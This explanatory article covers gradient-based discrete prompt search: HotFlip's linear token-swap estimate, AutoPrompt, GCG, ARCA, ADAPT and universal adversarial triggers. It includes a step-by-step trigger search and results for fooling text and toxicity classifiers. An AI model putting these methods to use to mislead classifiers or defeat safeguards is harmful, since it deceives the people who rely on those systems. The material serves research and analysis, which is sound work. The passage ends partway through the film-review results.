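# Gradient-based discrete prompt search: how AutoPrompt and universal adversarial triggers work and what they cost

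## Background: why a prompt cannot be trained like a set of weights

Gradient-based discrete prompt search is a family of methods for finding a short piece of text that makes a language model behave in a chosen way. The model stays the same and only its input text changes. "Discrete" means that the text consists of words or word fragments from the model's fixed vocabulary. "Gradient-based" means that the search is guided by derivatives, which are also used to train neural networks. The best-known early versions are universal adversarial triggers (2019) and AutoPrompt (2020). Universal adversarial triggers are short strings that push a model towards the same error whatever text they accompany. *AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) instead used the technique to find prompts that get a model to classify text or recall facts.

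Calculus works on quantities that vary smoothly, so it cannot be applied directly to words, which are discrete.

### From text to probabilities

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by giving every possible next word a probability. In the book's example, a model that receives the text "So long and thanks for" gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" a probability of 0.33.

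The units are tokens, which are pieces of text that the model reads as one item. A token is usually a whole word, sometimes part of a word, and occasionally a single character. The textbook's chapter *Words and Tokens* gives the example of a model that has no token for "lower" but can still read the word as "low" followed by "er". A model's vocabulary, written V, is the list of all tokens it can read, and |V| is the number of tokens in that list. Vocabularies typically contain 50,000, 100,000 or 200,000 tokens.

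A neural network computes with numbers, so a model first looks up each token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token. The embedding table has one row per token. In Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, the table has about 128,000 rows of 16,384 numbers each.

Jurafsky and Martin also describe the lookup as a multiplication. A one-hot vector represents the token as a list of length |V| with a 1 at the token's position and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying this vector by the embedding table returns only the token's row, because every other row is multiplied by zero. For example, a vocabulary might have four tokens with two-number embeddings: "good" (1.0, 2.0), "bad" (−1.0, 1.5), "film" (3.0, −1.0) and "the" (0.0, 0.2). The one-hot vector for "film" is (0, 0, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the table returns (3.0, −1.0).

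The model then passes the embeddings through many layers of arithmetic and computes one score for every token in V. Softmax converts these scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Left-to-right models such as GPT and Llama produce these probabilities for the next token. Masked models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which Shin and colleagues used, produce them for a blank anywhere in the text, using the words on both sides.

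### Loss, gradient and the two passes

The layers contain numbers called weights, and training means adjusting them to improve the predictions. This requires a measure of how bad a prediction is, called the loss. For language models, the loss is generally the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token. If "all" was the right continuation above, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. If the model had given "all" a probability of 0.9, the loss would have been about 0.11.

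The gradient is the list of slopes of the loss, one for each number that could change. Each slope is the rate at which the loss rises or falls when that number moves slightly. Nerrise (2026), in *An Exercise in Backpropagation*, a set of Stanford teaching slides, shows how to compute one with the formula f = (x + y) · z, where x = −2, y = 5 and z = −4. Let f play the part of the loss, x and y the part of the input, and z the part of a weight. (A real loss of the kind above is never negative, but the arithmetic is the same.)

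The forward pass runs from input to output, computing x + y = 3 and then 3 · (−4) = −12. The backward pass starts from that result and works back to the inputs. The last step multiplied the sum by z, so the slope of f with respect to the sum is z, which is −4, and the slope with respect to z is the sum, which is 3. The sum rises by one whenever x or y rises by one, so the slopes for x and y are also −4. As a check, raising x from −2 to −1.9 changes f by 0.1 · (−4) = −0.4, from −12 to −12.4.

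Gradient descent uses these slopes to reduce the loss. It moves each adjustable number a small distance in the downhill direction, recomputes the slopes and repeats. In training, the adjustable number would be the weight z. But the backward pass also produced slopes for x and y, so we could instead lower f by raising x and keeping z fixed. Prompt search takes this approach with a language model. It keeps the weights fixed and uses the slopes for the embeddings of the prompt's tokens.

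### A film review as a fill-in-the-blank

A model that already fills in blanks can judge whether a film review such as "a real joy." is favourable if the words "this movie was" and a blank are added after it. Shin and colleagues used this wording as their hand-written prompt. The review counts as positive if the model finds "fantastic" a more probable filler than "terrible". The words whose probabilities stand for the possible answers, here "fantastic" and "terrible", are called label tokens.

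A prompt does not change a model's weights. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, it changes only the context and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes from the context. The target model is the fixed model that the prompt is meant for.

"This movie was" may not be a good choice. If it gives "fantastic" a probability of 0.02 for this review, the loss is about 3.9. A wording that raised the probability to 0.3 would reduce the loss to 1.2. Shin and colleagues argue that models are highly sensitive to wording, so a bad prompt can make a model look less capable than it is. They also argue that people have little intuition for which phrasing suits which model. AutoPrompt therefore replaces the hand-written words with trigger tokens that the search can change, using the same tokens for every review.

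### The search problem and its size

The problem now has an exact form. Take N examples, each with an input text xᵢ and a correct label token yᵢ, and fix the number of prompt tokens at T. Find the prompt z = (z₁, …, z_T), with every token from V, that makes the average loss as small as possible:

minimise over z in V^T:  L(z) = (1/N) · Σᵢ −log p(yᵢ | z, xᵢ)

Here p(yᵢ | z, xᵢ) is the probability that the target model assigns to the correct label token, given the prompt and the input. *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) frames the same problem as maximising a reward rather than minimising a loss. The reward can be the share of correct answers, or a score for generated text when no correct answer exists.

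A prompt of T tokens from a vocabulary V can be written in |V|^T ways. Deng and colleagues tested prompts of two and of five tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token prompts and about 3 × 10²³ possible five-token prompts. At a million prompts a second, testing every five-token prompt would take around ten billion years. Even that rate is optimistic, because testing one prompt means running the model on every example. In the few-shot setting that Deng and colleagues used, with 16 labelled examples per class, a two-class task needs 32 forward passes per prompt, or about 10²⁵ for all five-token prompts.

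An obvious way to test fewer prompts is to settle one position at a time, trying every token in the first position and keeping the best before moving to the next. Five positions then require 5 × 50,000 = 250,000 prompts, or eight million forward passes on 32 examples. *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization* (2023) describes a search of this kind for a model that links text and images, and says its main drawback is having to go through the whole vocabulary at each step. The paper's remedy is to test only the next tokens that a language model suggests as likely. The position-by-position search can also miss good combinations, since a token that looks poor alone may be excellent next to another that the search has not yet placed. To avoid millions of forward passes, a practical method needs a quick way to tell which few of the 50,000 tokens are worth testing.

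### Why a small step lands on no token

Gradient descent seems like a natural way to find a prompt. It trains models with hundreds of billions of weights without testing alternatives one by one, and a five-token prompt is tiny by comparison.

The obstacle is that a prompt position can hold only one of |V| particular vectors, whereas a weight can move from 0.731 to 0.732 and the model still works. In the toy vocabulary, suppose the prompt contains "good", at (1.0, 2.0), and the backward pass shows the loss falling to the right and slightly downwards. Gradient descent then moves the vector to (1.06, 1.96). The loss is probably lower there, but no token has that embedding, so it can't be entered as text.

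One could round the vector to the nearest token, an operation called projection. The nearest token is "good" again, less than 0.1 away, while every other token is more than two units away. The next step starts from the same place with the same slopes, so it ends at (1.06, 1.96) again and rounds back to "good". *Hard Prompts Made Easy* (Wen, Goldblum and colleagues, 2023) describes this stagnation in real searches, where it occurs when the neighbouring tokens are far away and the step size is badly tuned. A much larger step might reach another token, but the slope describes the loss close to "good" and may be quite wrong at that distance.

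The same problem arises with one-hot vectors. If the vector for "good" changes slightly from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (0.97, 0.03, 0, 0), the table returns an embedding that is 97% "good" and 3% "bad". The model can compute with this blend, but it doesn't correspond to any piece of text.

The loss has a gradient at the prompt because it is differentiable with respect to the token embeddings. *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering* (2025) says that discrete tokens "are not directly differentiable", which is true of the choice between tokens. A small gradient step generally changes an embedding into a vector that matches no token. Wen and colleagues draw a parallel with networks whose weights may take only two values, where rounding after each gradient step gives up the convergence guarantees of continuous optimisation.

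Rounding also maps infinitely many vectors to the same token, because it divides the whole space into one region per token, as *Prompt Waywardness* (2021) points out. A vector can move far without leaving its region. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) trained free vectors for six models and found that 84–100% of them were still closer to their starting token than to any other, although in five of the models most had moved far from it.

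### Hard prompts and soft prompts

One response is to drop the requirement that the prompt be text. A soft prompt is a short sequence of trainable vectors that replaces token embeddings at the model's input. *Soft Prompts for Evaluation* (2025) describes the standard method, which holds the model's weights fixed and updates the vectors by gradient descent on the loss. The vectors can take any value, so every small update is usable. A prompt made of real tokens is called a hard prompt.

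Gradient descent suits soft prompts well, but Wen and colleagues give practical reasons to search for hard ones. A hard prompt found on one model can be used on another, whereas a soft prompt is tied to the embedding space of the model that produced it, and another model's embeddings may have a different number of dimensions. Hard prompts can also be entered into the many services that accept only text. Deng and colleagues add that people can read hard prompts, though the ones that a search finds are often gibberish.

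*Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) observes that a model is trained only on real token embeddings and so never learns anything about the space between them. It suggests that the model's behaviour there may be highly irregular. If so, the model could respond quite differently to a token than to a vector very close to it.

### Access to the model, and three ways to search

A backward pass requires access to the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) sets out the usual terms for levels of access. With black-box access, a user can submit inputs and see outputs. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients. Grey-box access is in between and may include, for instance, output probabilities. The loss above depends on these probabilities, so if a service returns them for the label tokens, an outsider can compute the loss of any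 prompt, though not its gradient. If the service returns only text, the outsider can do little more than count correct answers.

Anyone with the hardware to run an open-weight model can have white-box access to it, because its developer has published the weights. But the strongest models are mostly closed. *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) notes that the most powerful ones run on their providers' machines and that users can only query them, and *Stabilizing Black-Box Prompt Optimization with Textual Regularization and Signal Aggregation* (2025) calls gradient-guided search infeasible for these models.

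Two of the three main ways of searching for a hard prompt avoid the problem. Gradient-free search proposes candidate prompts, scores each by running the target model and keeps the best. *ExecTune* (2026) lists recent versions that evolve a population of prompts or have a language model criticise and rewrite them. Reinforcement learning trains a smaller network to write prompts, with the target model's performance as the reward. Gradient search needs white-box access. It uses the gradient of the loss at the prompt's embeddings to estimate which token swaps would lower the loss, then tests the most promising swaps with forward passes.

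## Predicting the effect of a token swap from one gradient, and when the prediction fails

One backward pass is enough to predict how the loss would change for every possible replacement of a prompt token. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced the method to find single-character changes that cause a text classifier to output the wrong category. The same formula works for prompt search, where the goal is usually to lower the loss rather than raise it. Universal adversarial triggers and AutoPrompt use it to rank tokens.

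### A slope for every token

The derivation starts from the embedding lookup written as multiplication by a one-hot vector. Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) explain in *ADAPT* that this form matters because multiplication has a derivative, unlike picking a row out of a table.

Take one position in the prompt. Let x_v be the entry for token v in that position's one-hot vector, and e_v the embedding of token v. The embedding that enters the model is

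e = Σ_v x_v · e_v

If the current token is a, then e equals e_a. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to e, which the backward pass computes. Raising x_v by a small amount ε moves e by ε · e_v, and this changes the loss by about ε times the dot product of e_v and g. (A dot product multiplies the matching entries of two vectors and adds up the results.) The slope of the loss with respect to a one-hot entry is therefore

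∂L/∂x_v = e_v · g

Swapping token a for token b lowers x_a from 1 to 0 and raises x_b from 0 to 1. If the slopes stayed the same all the way, the loss would change by

(e_b − e_a) · g

Computing this linear estimate for the whole vocabulary takes one multiplication of the embedding table by g. When the loss is an average over many examples that share the prompt, g is the average of their gradients at that position.

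In the background section's toy vocabulary, a gradient step moved "good" from (1.0, 2.0) to (1.06, 1.96), which rounded back to "good". With a step size of 0.1, the gradient is (−0.6, 0.4). Its dot products with the embeddings are 0.2 for "good", 1.2 for "bad" at (−1.0, 1.5), −2.2 for "film" at (3.0, −1.0) and 0.08 for "the" at (0.0, 0.2). Subtracting the value for "good" gives estimated changes in loss of +1.0 for "bad", −2.4 for "film" and −0.12 for "the". "Film" has the largest estimated decrease, so the same gradient can still be used to choose a swap even though the rounding method left "good" in place.

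Only the derivative treats tokens as continuous. The slope describes what would happen if the input became a blend of 99% "good" and 1% "film", and the estimate extends that slope to 100% "film". The model itself runs only on real tokens, first on "good" to produce the gradient and then on "film" if the search tries the swap, so the final prompt doesn't need to be rounded to real tokens.

### Comparing tokens and comparing positions

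The estimate (e_b − e_a) · g equals e_b · g − e_a · g. At a single position, e_a · g is the same for every possible replacement, so a search can drop it and rank tokens by e_b · g alone without changing their order. Jones, Dragan and colleagues (2023), in *Automatically Auditing Large Language Models via Discrete Optimization*, omit a constant from their ranking for the same reason.

The current token's score doesn't cancel when comparing swaps at different positions, because each position has its own current token and gradient. Suppose the current token scores 0.2 at the first position and the best replacement scores −2.2. At the second position, the current token scores −3.0 and the best replacement scores −3.5. The estimated change is −2.4 at the first position and −0.5 at the second, so the first swap looks better even though the second replacement has the lower score.

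A search that picks the position and the token together therefore needs the full formula. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) uses such a search to change words in a model's written reasoning so that another model learns less from it. The search selects the position and word with the largest estimated effect.

*Corpus Poisoning via Approximate Greedy Gradient Descent* (Su, Nakov and Cardie, 2024) describes a method that avoids comparing scores across positions. The method ranks tokens separately at each position, takes the same number of candidates from each, and runs the model on all of them. The shorter score is enough for the ranking because the method uses only measured losses to choose between positions.

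### How HotFlip uses the estimate

Ebrahimi and colleagues call replacing one character with another a flip. They represent a flip as a vector with −1 at the old character's entry, 1 at the new one's and 0 elsewhere, and estimate its effect from the slope of the loss in that direction. This slope is the formula above, and one forward and one backward pass are enough to compute it for every position and character. An insertion or deletion counts as a series of flips, because the later characters in the word all shift by one place. To compare edits with different numbers of flips, the method divides each estimate by the norm of its vector.

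Fooling the classifier usually takes several flips. HotFlip finds them with a beam search, which keeps the b best altered texts after each step. It recomputes the gradient after each flip and scores an altered text by summing the estimates for its flips. Universal adversarial triggers also use a beam search.

A beam search of width b takes O(br) forward passes and as many backward passes to choose r flips. Measuring every possible flip instead would take O(brL|V|) forward passes, where L is the length of the text in characters and |V| is the size of the alphabet. With a beam of 10, 20 flips, a text of 200 characters and an alphabet of 70, the gradient method takes about 200 passes of each kind, while measuring every flip takes about 2.8 million forward passes.

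Ebrahimi and colleagues tested HotFlip on a character-level classifier that sorts news articles into world, sports, business, and science and technology. They used a beam width of 10 and allowed changes to at most 10% of the characters. The search fooled the classifier on more than 90% of the articles, even when success required a confidence of at least 0.9 in a wrong category. When a confidence of 0.5 was enough, the search changed 4.18% of the characters on average. In one article, changing "mood" to "mooP" turned a 57% prediction of "World" into a 95% prediction of "Sci/Tech". Such changes hardly affected people, whose median accuracy was 85.7% on altered articles and 87.5% on the originals.

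The attack was much less effective on whole words. Ebrahimi and colleagues allowed only replacements with a similar embedding and the same part of speech, so that the meaning would probably stay the same. Under these constraints, one or two swaps could fool a film-review classifier on only 2% of the reviews it had classified correctly.

These results show that the estimate is useful, but not that it is accurate. An attacker with thousands of possible flips needs only a few that work, so it doesn't matter if the search misses better ones or gets the size of the effect wrong. Prompt search needs a more accurate estimate because it tries to get the loss as low as possible, and each swap has to improve on the last.

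### Why the top-ranked token can make things worse

A small example shows how the estimate can be wrong. Let the token embeddings be a = (0, 0), b = (1, 0), c = (3, 0) and d = (0.5, 0.2), and let the loss at a point (x, y) be (x − 1)² + y². The gradient is then (2(x − 1), 2y). At the current token, a, the loss is 1 and the gradient is (−2, 0).

The linear estimate of the change in loss is the dot product of (−2, 0) with the move from a to the new token. For c the move is (3, 0), so the estimate is −6. But the loss actually rises by 3, to (3 − 1)² = 4. The table gives the same calculation for the other tokens.

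| Swap from a to | Linear estimate | Second-order term | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = (1, 0) | −2 | +1 | −1 |
| c = (3, 0) | −6 | +9 | +3 |
| d = (0.5, 0.2) | −1 | +0.29 | −0.71 |

The second-order term accounts for the whole error. If the move is δ, a Taylor expansion gives the change in loss as

g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ + higher-order terms

The first term is the linear estimate. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describe how quickly each slope changes as the input moves. In this example, the slope in each direction rises by 2 for every unit of movement, so ½ δᵀHδ is the squared length of the move: 1 for b, 9 for c, and 0.25 + 0.04 = 0.29 for d. The loss is quadratic, so there are no higher-order terms, and adding the two columns gives the exact change.

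From a to c, the loss falls from 1 to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1, then climbs to 4. The slope at a describes only the start of this path. Moving twice as far in the same direction doubles the linear estimate but quadruples the second-order term. Distant tokens in the downhill direction therefore tend to score better under the linear estimate, even though it is least reliable for them.

If the search relied on the estimate alone, it would choose c and raise the loss. Suppose it instead tests the two top-ranked tokens, c and b, with forward passes. It measures a loss of 4 for c and 0 for b, so it chooses b, the best of the four tokens. These two tokens are the candidate set, whose size is written k. The estimate still saves work because it only has to place a good token among the top k. With a vocabulary of 50,000 and k = 10, the search would need 10 tests instead of 49,999. A larger k protects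 better against errors in the estimate but requires more forward passes.

### How large the error is in language models

A real language model applies many layers of nonlinear functions to the embeddings, so the error in the gradient's prediction has no simple formula. Many of the direct measurements of this error come from interpretability research, which studies how a model's internal parts produce its behaviour. In activation patching, researchers replace one internal activation with its value from a slightly different prompt and measure how the output changes. This takes a separate forward pass for every part they examine, so Nanda's *Attribution Patching* proposed estimating the effects with gradients instead.

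Multiplying the gradient by the difference between two activations estimates the effect of replacing one with the other. The same calculation estimates the effect of a token swap at the model's input, where the activation is the token's embedding. Errors at inner layers may differ in size from errors at the input, but they have the same cause.

The errors can be large. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (2023) compared estimated and true effects for connections inside a model and found an R² of 0.27, meaning that a straight line fitted to the estimates explained only 27% of the variation in the true effects. The line's slope was 0.531, so on average the estimates were about twice the true effects. The estimate for b in the four-token example is also twice the true change.

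Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, measured the error for 14 combinations of model and task, using models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. They averaged the error over the five parts with the largest true effect and expressed it as a percentage of the range of true effects. The error was 15–22% when the two prompts differed by a swapped name, and 42–69% on factual-recall prompts in which a random token replaced one of the originals. The same kind of random replacement gave errors of 7–44% in a number-comparison task, so the size of the error depends on the task as well as on the swap.

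#### Where the curvature comes from

Zhang and Wang found that most of the error came from how the rest of the network responded to the change, not from a neuron's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as the activation function's local curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Local curvature is easy to compute, but using it to correct the estimates gave errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

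One known source of error is attention, which uses softmax to turn scores into weights that determine how much each token draws on the others. *AtP* (2024) points out that when only one score changes, its weight follows an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. For example, a score of 6 gives an attention weight of 0.998, where the slope is about 0.0025. The linear estimate therefore predicts that lowering the score by 8 would reduce the weight by 0.02, but the weight actually drops by 0.88, to 0.12. A swap that redirects the model's attention can thus look as if it would do almost nothing, and the search may miss a good token. The error for c was different, because quadratic curvature made that estimate too optimistic.

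Another suspected cause of the inaccurate estimates was layer normalisation, a step that rescales a model's activations. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) tested this on GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and reported that the estimates were no more accurate in a version of the model without the step.

In *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable* (2020), researchers altered a sentiment classifier's gradients to point to stop words, common words such as "the" and "of". HotFlip then tried to replace the stop words before the words that mattered. Although this manipulation was deliberate, it shows that a model's gradient at one input need not reflect which words its output depends on.

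#### Correcting the estimate

The second-order term causes much of the error, so Zhang and Wang computed it and added it to the estimate. They used a Hessian-vector product, which gives the curvature in one direction without building the whole Hessian. This correction usually reduced the error. On the name-swap task, it lowered GPT-2's error from 18% to 12%. But it raised the error for Pythia-410M, another small language model, from 22% to 47%, because the change in activation was too large for a second-order formula to describe. Splitting the change into five smaller steps and recomputing the slopes and curvature at each one brought Pythia's error down to 18%.

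This correction is of little use in a token search. Each replacement token lies in a different direction and needs its own Hessian-vector product, which takes more compute than a forward pass. A forward pass gives the true loss, so it makes more sense to run one on a promising token than to refine the estimate of its loss.

Another option, which takes less computation, is to use the errors those tests reveal to correct other estimates. In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026) found that errors within one prompt often have the same sign. They measured a small sample exactly and shifted all the other estimates by the sample's median error. This reduced the average error by up to 26% compared with spending the same computation on checking the largest estimates. In GPT-2, four parts of the model accounted for 80% of the total error. The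 errors also tended to recur from prompt to prompt, so measurements on a few prompts could correct estimates on later ones.

Only the recurring errors look useful for choosing tokens. Adding the same amount to every estimate at a position doesn't change the ranking, just as dropping e_a · g doesn't. A separate correction for each token could change the ranking if the estimate repeatedly misjudges the same tokens. Whether it does is still an open question, because Zhang and colleagues studied a model's internal parts rather than tokens.

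#### Smaller alphabets

Biologists use the same linear estimate on models that make predictions from DNA sequences. They often want to know how changing each letter in a sequence would affect the prediction, which normally requires a forward pass for every possible change. Sasse, Chikina and Mostafavi (2024), in *Quick and effective approximation of in silico saturation mutagenesis experiments*, replaced these passes with the estimate. The estimates resembled the exact results about as closely as exact results from different models resembled each other, and the method worked across several model designs.

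Valencia and Hendrix (2023), in *Improving deep models of protein-coding potential with a Fourier-transform architecture*, had more trouble efficiently approximating the effects of single-letter changes in a model that predicts whether an RNA sequence codes for a protein. To get better estimates, they used integrated gradients, which combines gradients from several points along a path instead of relying on one. The linear estimate can evidently fail even with a small alphabet, since its accuracy also depends on the model.

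### How often the gradient finds a good token

A prompt search can tolerate large errors in the gradient estimate if the estimate still ranks good tokens near the top. Su and colleagues compared the gradient's ranking of replacement tokens with the ranking by true effect in dense retrievers, which find relevant passages by representing questions and passages as vectors. The gradient ranked the best token first 9% of the time and in the top ten 58% of the time.

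A search that took the gradient's first choice would therefore miss the best swap nine times out of ten. If it tested ten candidates, it would find the best swap more than half the time. A search that misses the best token may still make progress, because another candidate may also lower the loss and the search can try again at the next step.

In *White-to-Black*, Gil, Chai and colleagues (2019) note that HotFlip's estimate is "not guaranteed to be correct", and they built a version that uses the gradient to narrow down the options and then runs the model on many more of them than HotFlip does. The task was to alter characters in toxic comments until a classifier no longer recognised them as toxic. Random changes took 56 flips on average. Even without the extra tests, HotFlip took only 13.8 when it kept just the best text at each step, and 4.5 with a beam of 10. The version with extra tests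 took 3.2, but each flip needed about four times as much computation as with the beam of 10.

#### Taking the gradient somewhere else

The estimate relies on the slope at the current token, which may not predict the loss well at tokens far away. Jones and colleagues instead average the gradients at several randomly chosen tokens. They suggest that this reduces noise and describes the loss better across all possible tokens.

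The four-token example shows how averaging can help. The gradient is (−2, 0) at a, (0, 0) at b, (4, 0) at c and (−1, 0.4) at d, so the average is (0.25, 0.1). The dot products with this average are 0.25 for b, 0.75 for c and 0.145 for d. Lower is better, so c drops from first place to last. The new ranking wrongly puts d ahead of b, but testing the top two would again find b.

Jones and colleagues compared AutoPrompt's search, which takes a single gradient at the current token, with their own method, ARCA, which averages several gradients. One task was to find a prompt that a model would complete with the name of a particular US senator. On GPT-2, ARCA succeeded in 72% of attempts and AutoPrompt in 58%. On the larger GPT-J, the figures were 58% and 50%. The advantage came from averaging, because the output was fixed in this task and ARCA's other changes are for harder tasks where the search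 also chooses the output.

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Bridge the Gap Between CV and NLP!*, also argue that a single jump to another token can be too long for a linear approximation. They instead take many small steps through the embedding space and recompute the gradient at each one. Unlike HotFlip, this method runs the model on vectors that match no token and must then turn them back into text.

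### Searching for prompts that activate a feature

Cardoso and colleagues tested the estimate in a full prompt search with a harmless goal. They wanted to find out what certain features of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google, respond to. A feature is a direction in the model's activations that tends to be active when the text contains a particular pattern. One feature responds to Marvel films and another to words such as "bit" and "little". The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network trained to represent the model's activations with only a few features at a time.

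Researchers usually interpret a feature by running the model on a large collection of text and looking at the passages that activate it most. Cardoso and colleagues instead searched for a prompt of about ten tokens that would activate the feature as strongly as possible, using the negative of the activation as the loss.

Their main test of the linear estimate used Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a 2023 search method based on HotFlip. GCG picks a random position in the prompt and draws candidates at random from the tokens with the best estimates there. It then runs the model on each candidate and keeps the one with the lowest loss.

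#### How reliable the estimate was

For 50 features, Cardoso and colleagues took prompts from earlier GCG runs and generated 128 new token swaps for each prompt. They drew 64 from the 1,024 tokens with the best gradient estimates. They chose the other 64 without gradients, from tokens the model predicted were likely at that position. They then recorded which swaps increased the feature's activation and where the gradient had ranked those swaps.

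The estimate was poor at separating helpful swaps from useless ones. Among the first 64, a high rank made little difference to the chance of an improvement, and swaps near the top of the 1,024 were only slightly more likely to help than swaps near the bottom. But the estimate did rank some of the best swaps highly. The improvements near the top were larger and accounted for a disproportionate share of the total gain.

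Many of the helpful swaps taken from the model's predictions had middling or very poor gradient ranks. Those at the very bottom were mostly punctuation and formatting tokens, which the gradient estimate seemed to undervalue systematically. GCG would never have tried them, because it draws only from the top of the ranking.

When Cardoso and colleagues also drew tokens uniformly from the whole vocabulary, more of the improvements did come from better-ranked tokens. This fits the first result, since the top 1,024 tokens are already a small part of the vocabulary. The gradient is useful for finding a part of the vocabulary where good tokens are more common, but much less useful for choosing among the tokens there. Drawing candidates at random from a fairly long list, as GCG does, therefore loses little compared with strictly following the ranking, and makes the search less likely to test the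 same tokens repeatedly.

#### The starting prompt and local minima

Even a perfect estimate of each swap's effect would not guarantee a good prompt. A search that changes one token at a time can reach a local minimum, a prompt that no single swap improves even though better prompts exist. If a feature responds only to a certain pair of words, adding either word alone may do nothing, so the search may never find the pair.

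Cardoso and colleagues ran GCG repeatedly on 50 mostly difficult features from the model's last three layers, starting from either a prompt the model had written or one made of random tokens. Runs from the same prompt often reached very different activations, because GCG chooses positions and candidates at random. The median gap between the best and worst run was 20% of the feature's highest activation in the text collection.

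The starting prompt also had a modest effect. The prompt written by the model led to a higher activation in 62% of comparisons. A single run from either prompt is an unreliable guide to what the search can achieve. A simple remedy is to run several searches in parallel and keep the best result, as GCG did with six prompts in the main comparison.

#### Gradient search against forward passes alone

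That comparison covered 486 features from six layers. It included BEAST, a gradient-free beam search that builds a prompt from left to right. BEAST extends each partial prompt with tokens that are likely under the model, measures the feature's activation on each result, and keeps the best. Each search took about 80 seconds on one NVIDIA A40 GPU. Because BEAST runs no backward passes, it could keep 128 partial prompts and try 32 extensions of each in that time.

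GCG found the prompt that activated the feature more strongly for 56.4% of the features, and BEAST did for 43.6%. GCG did better on features in the early layers, while BEAST did slightly better in the last ones. Cardoso and colleagues did not establish why. One possibility is that the loss departs further from the linear estimate for features in later layers, because more of the network lies between them and the prompt.

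GCG and BEAST differ in more than their use of gradients, so the result doesn't isolate what gradients contribute. GCG can revise any token, whereas BEAST can only add tokens at the end. This especially limits BEAST here because the search measures the feature's activation at the last token. If a feature responds only to the word "foo", BEAST may keep adding "foo" when improving the words before it would work better. A gradient-free search that could revise earlier tokens might perform as well as GCG.

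Because the two methods often failed on different features, Cardoso and colleagues proposed combining them in a method called ADAPT. It starts with several separate beam searches that can also insert tokens in the middle of a prompt, then improves the prompts with token swaps. At each swap step, it takes candidates from either the gradient or the model's predictions, with equal probability. It keeps the best prompts from each of three groups to avoid ending up with many versions of the same prompt.

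ADAPT beat GCG on 70.4% of the features and BEAST on 84.0%, again in about 80 seconds per search. It differs from both in several ways, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain came from the gradient. But they show that a search can do better by drawing only some of its candidates from the linear estimate. The model's predictions supply useful tokens that the gradient ranks too low, and the initial beam search makes the final result depend less on an arbitrary starting prompt.

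## Universal adversarial triggers: one token sequence for every input

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) used HotFlip's linear estimate to search for universal triggers, short token sequences that push a model towards one wrong answer whatever the input. The targets included models that classify film reviews, compare two sentences, answer questions about a paragraph and continue a piece of text.

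### From one input to all of them

Suppose a model classifies film reviews as positive or negative. An attack on a single input takes one positive review, x, and searches for tokens z that, when added to the start of the review, make the model classify it as negative. The search minimises the loss L(ỹ, f(z; x)), where ỹ is the wrong label and f(z; x) is the model's output. The attacker must run a new search, with access to the model's gradients, for every review.

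A universal attack looks for a single z that works on all positive reviews. It minimises the expected loss

minimise over z:  E_{x∼D} [ L(ỹ, f(z; x)) ]

where D is the distribution of inputs and E is the average over it. In practice the search averages over a sample. The result is the prompt objective from the background section, with the same wrong answer ỹ in place of every correct label.

A universal trigger is harder to find because it can't exploit the wording of any particular review. But the search has to succeed only once, and then anyone can paste the trigger in front of a review without access to the model. Wallace and colleagues also wanted to use triggers to study models. If a few tokens mislead a model on almost every input, they probably exploit a general pattern the model has learned rather than an oddity of one example.

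### The search, step by step

The attacker first chooses the trigger's length. Longer triggers are generally more effective but easier to notice. For film reviews, Wallace and colleagues used three words and started the search from "the the the". Other starting points led to a similar final loss, which suggests that many effective triggers exist.

Each round of the search has four steps:

1. Put the current trigger in front of a batch of positive reviews and run a forward and a backward pass, with "negative" as the target answer. Average the gradient over the batch at each trigger position.
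2. At each position, rank the whole vocabulary by the linear estimate and keep the best k tokens as the candidate set.
3. Go through the positions from left to right, test the candidates with forward passes on the batch, and keep the sequences with the lowest loss.
4. Make the best sequence the new trigger and repeat with another batch.

The third step is a beam search. With 20 candidates per position and a beam of 5, the search tries 20 tokens in the first position and keeps the five best sequences. It then tries 20 tokens in the second position of each, which makes 100 sequences, and again keeps the best five. The third position repeats this step, so a three-word trigger takes 20 + 100 + 100 = 220 tests per round. With a beam of 1, the search keeps only the best sequence after each position and needs 60 tests.

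A wider beam substantially improved the attacks on reading comprehension but made little or no difference to those on classifiers. One likely reason is that a single word can mislead a classifier, whereas reading-comprehension triggers depend more on how their words fit together.

With the beam fixed at 1, testing more candidates did make the attack on a film-review classifier much stronger. This fits the evidence in the previous section that the linear estimate is better at finding a promising group of tokens than at picking the best one. Wallace and colleagues settled on a beam of 1 with 20 candidates for reviews, 40 for sentence pairs and 100 for text generation. For reading comprehension, they used a beam of 5 with 20 candidates. They had limited computing power and expected larger values to work better. They also tried moving the embeddings along the gradient and rounding to the nearest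 token, but this converged more slowly.

The search needs adjustments for two kinds of model. Some models split words into smaller tokens, and replacing a token can change where the splits fall. For example, if the search places "low" next to "er", a model that has a token for "lower" may process the pair as that one token. The search therefore converts the trigger to text after each replacement and splits it again. Models built on ELMo have no fixed table of word embeddings to rank, because ELMo's embedding of a word depends on the surrounding words. For these models, the search replaces characters instead.

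### Film reviews

Wallace and colleagues searched for triggers on one part of each dataset and measured their effect on another. They first attacked a film review classifier they had trained, a recurrent network that reads text word by word. They banned opinion words from the triggers, because putting "amazing" in front of a negative review would trivially make it look positive.

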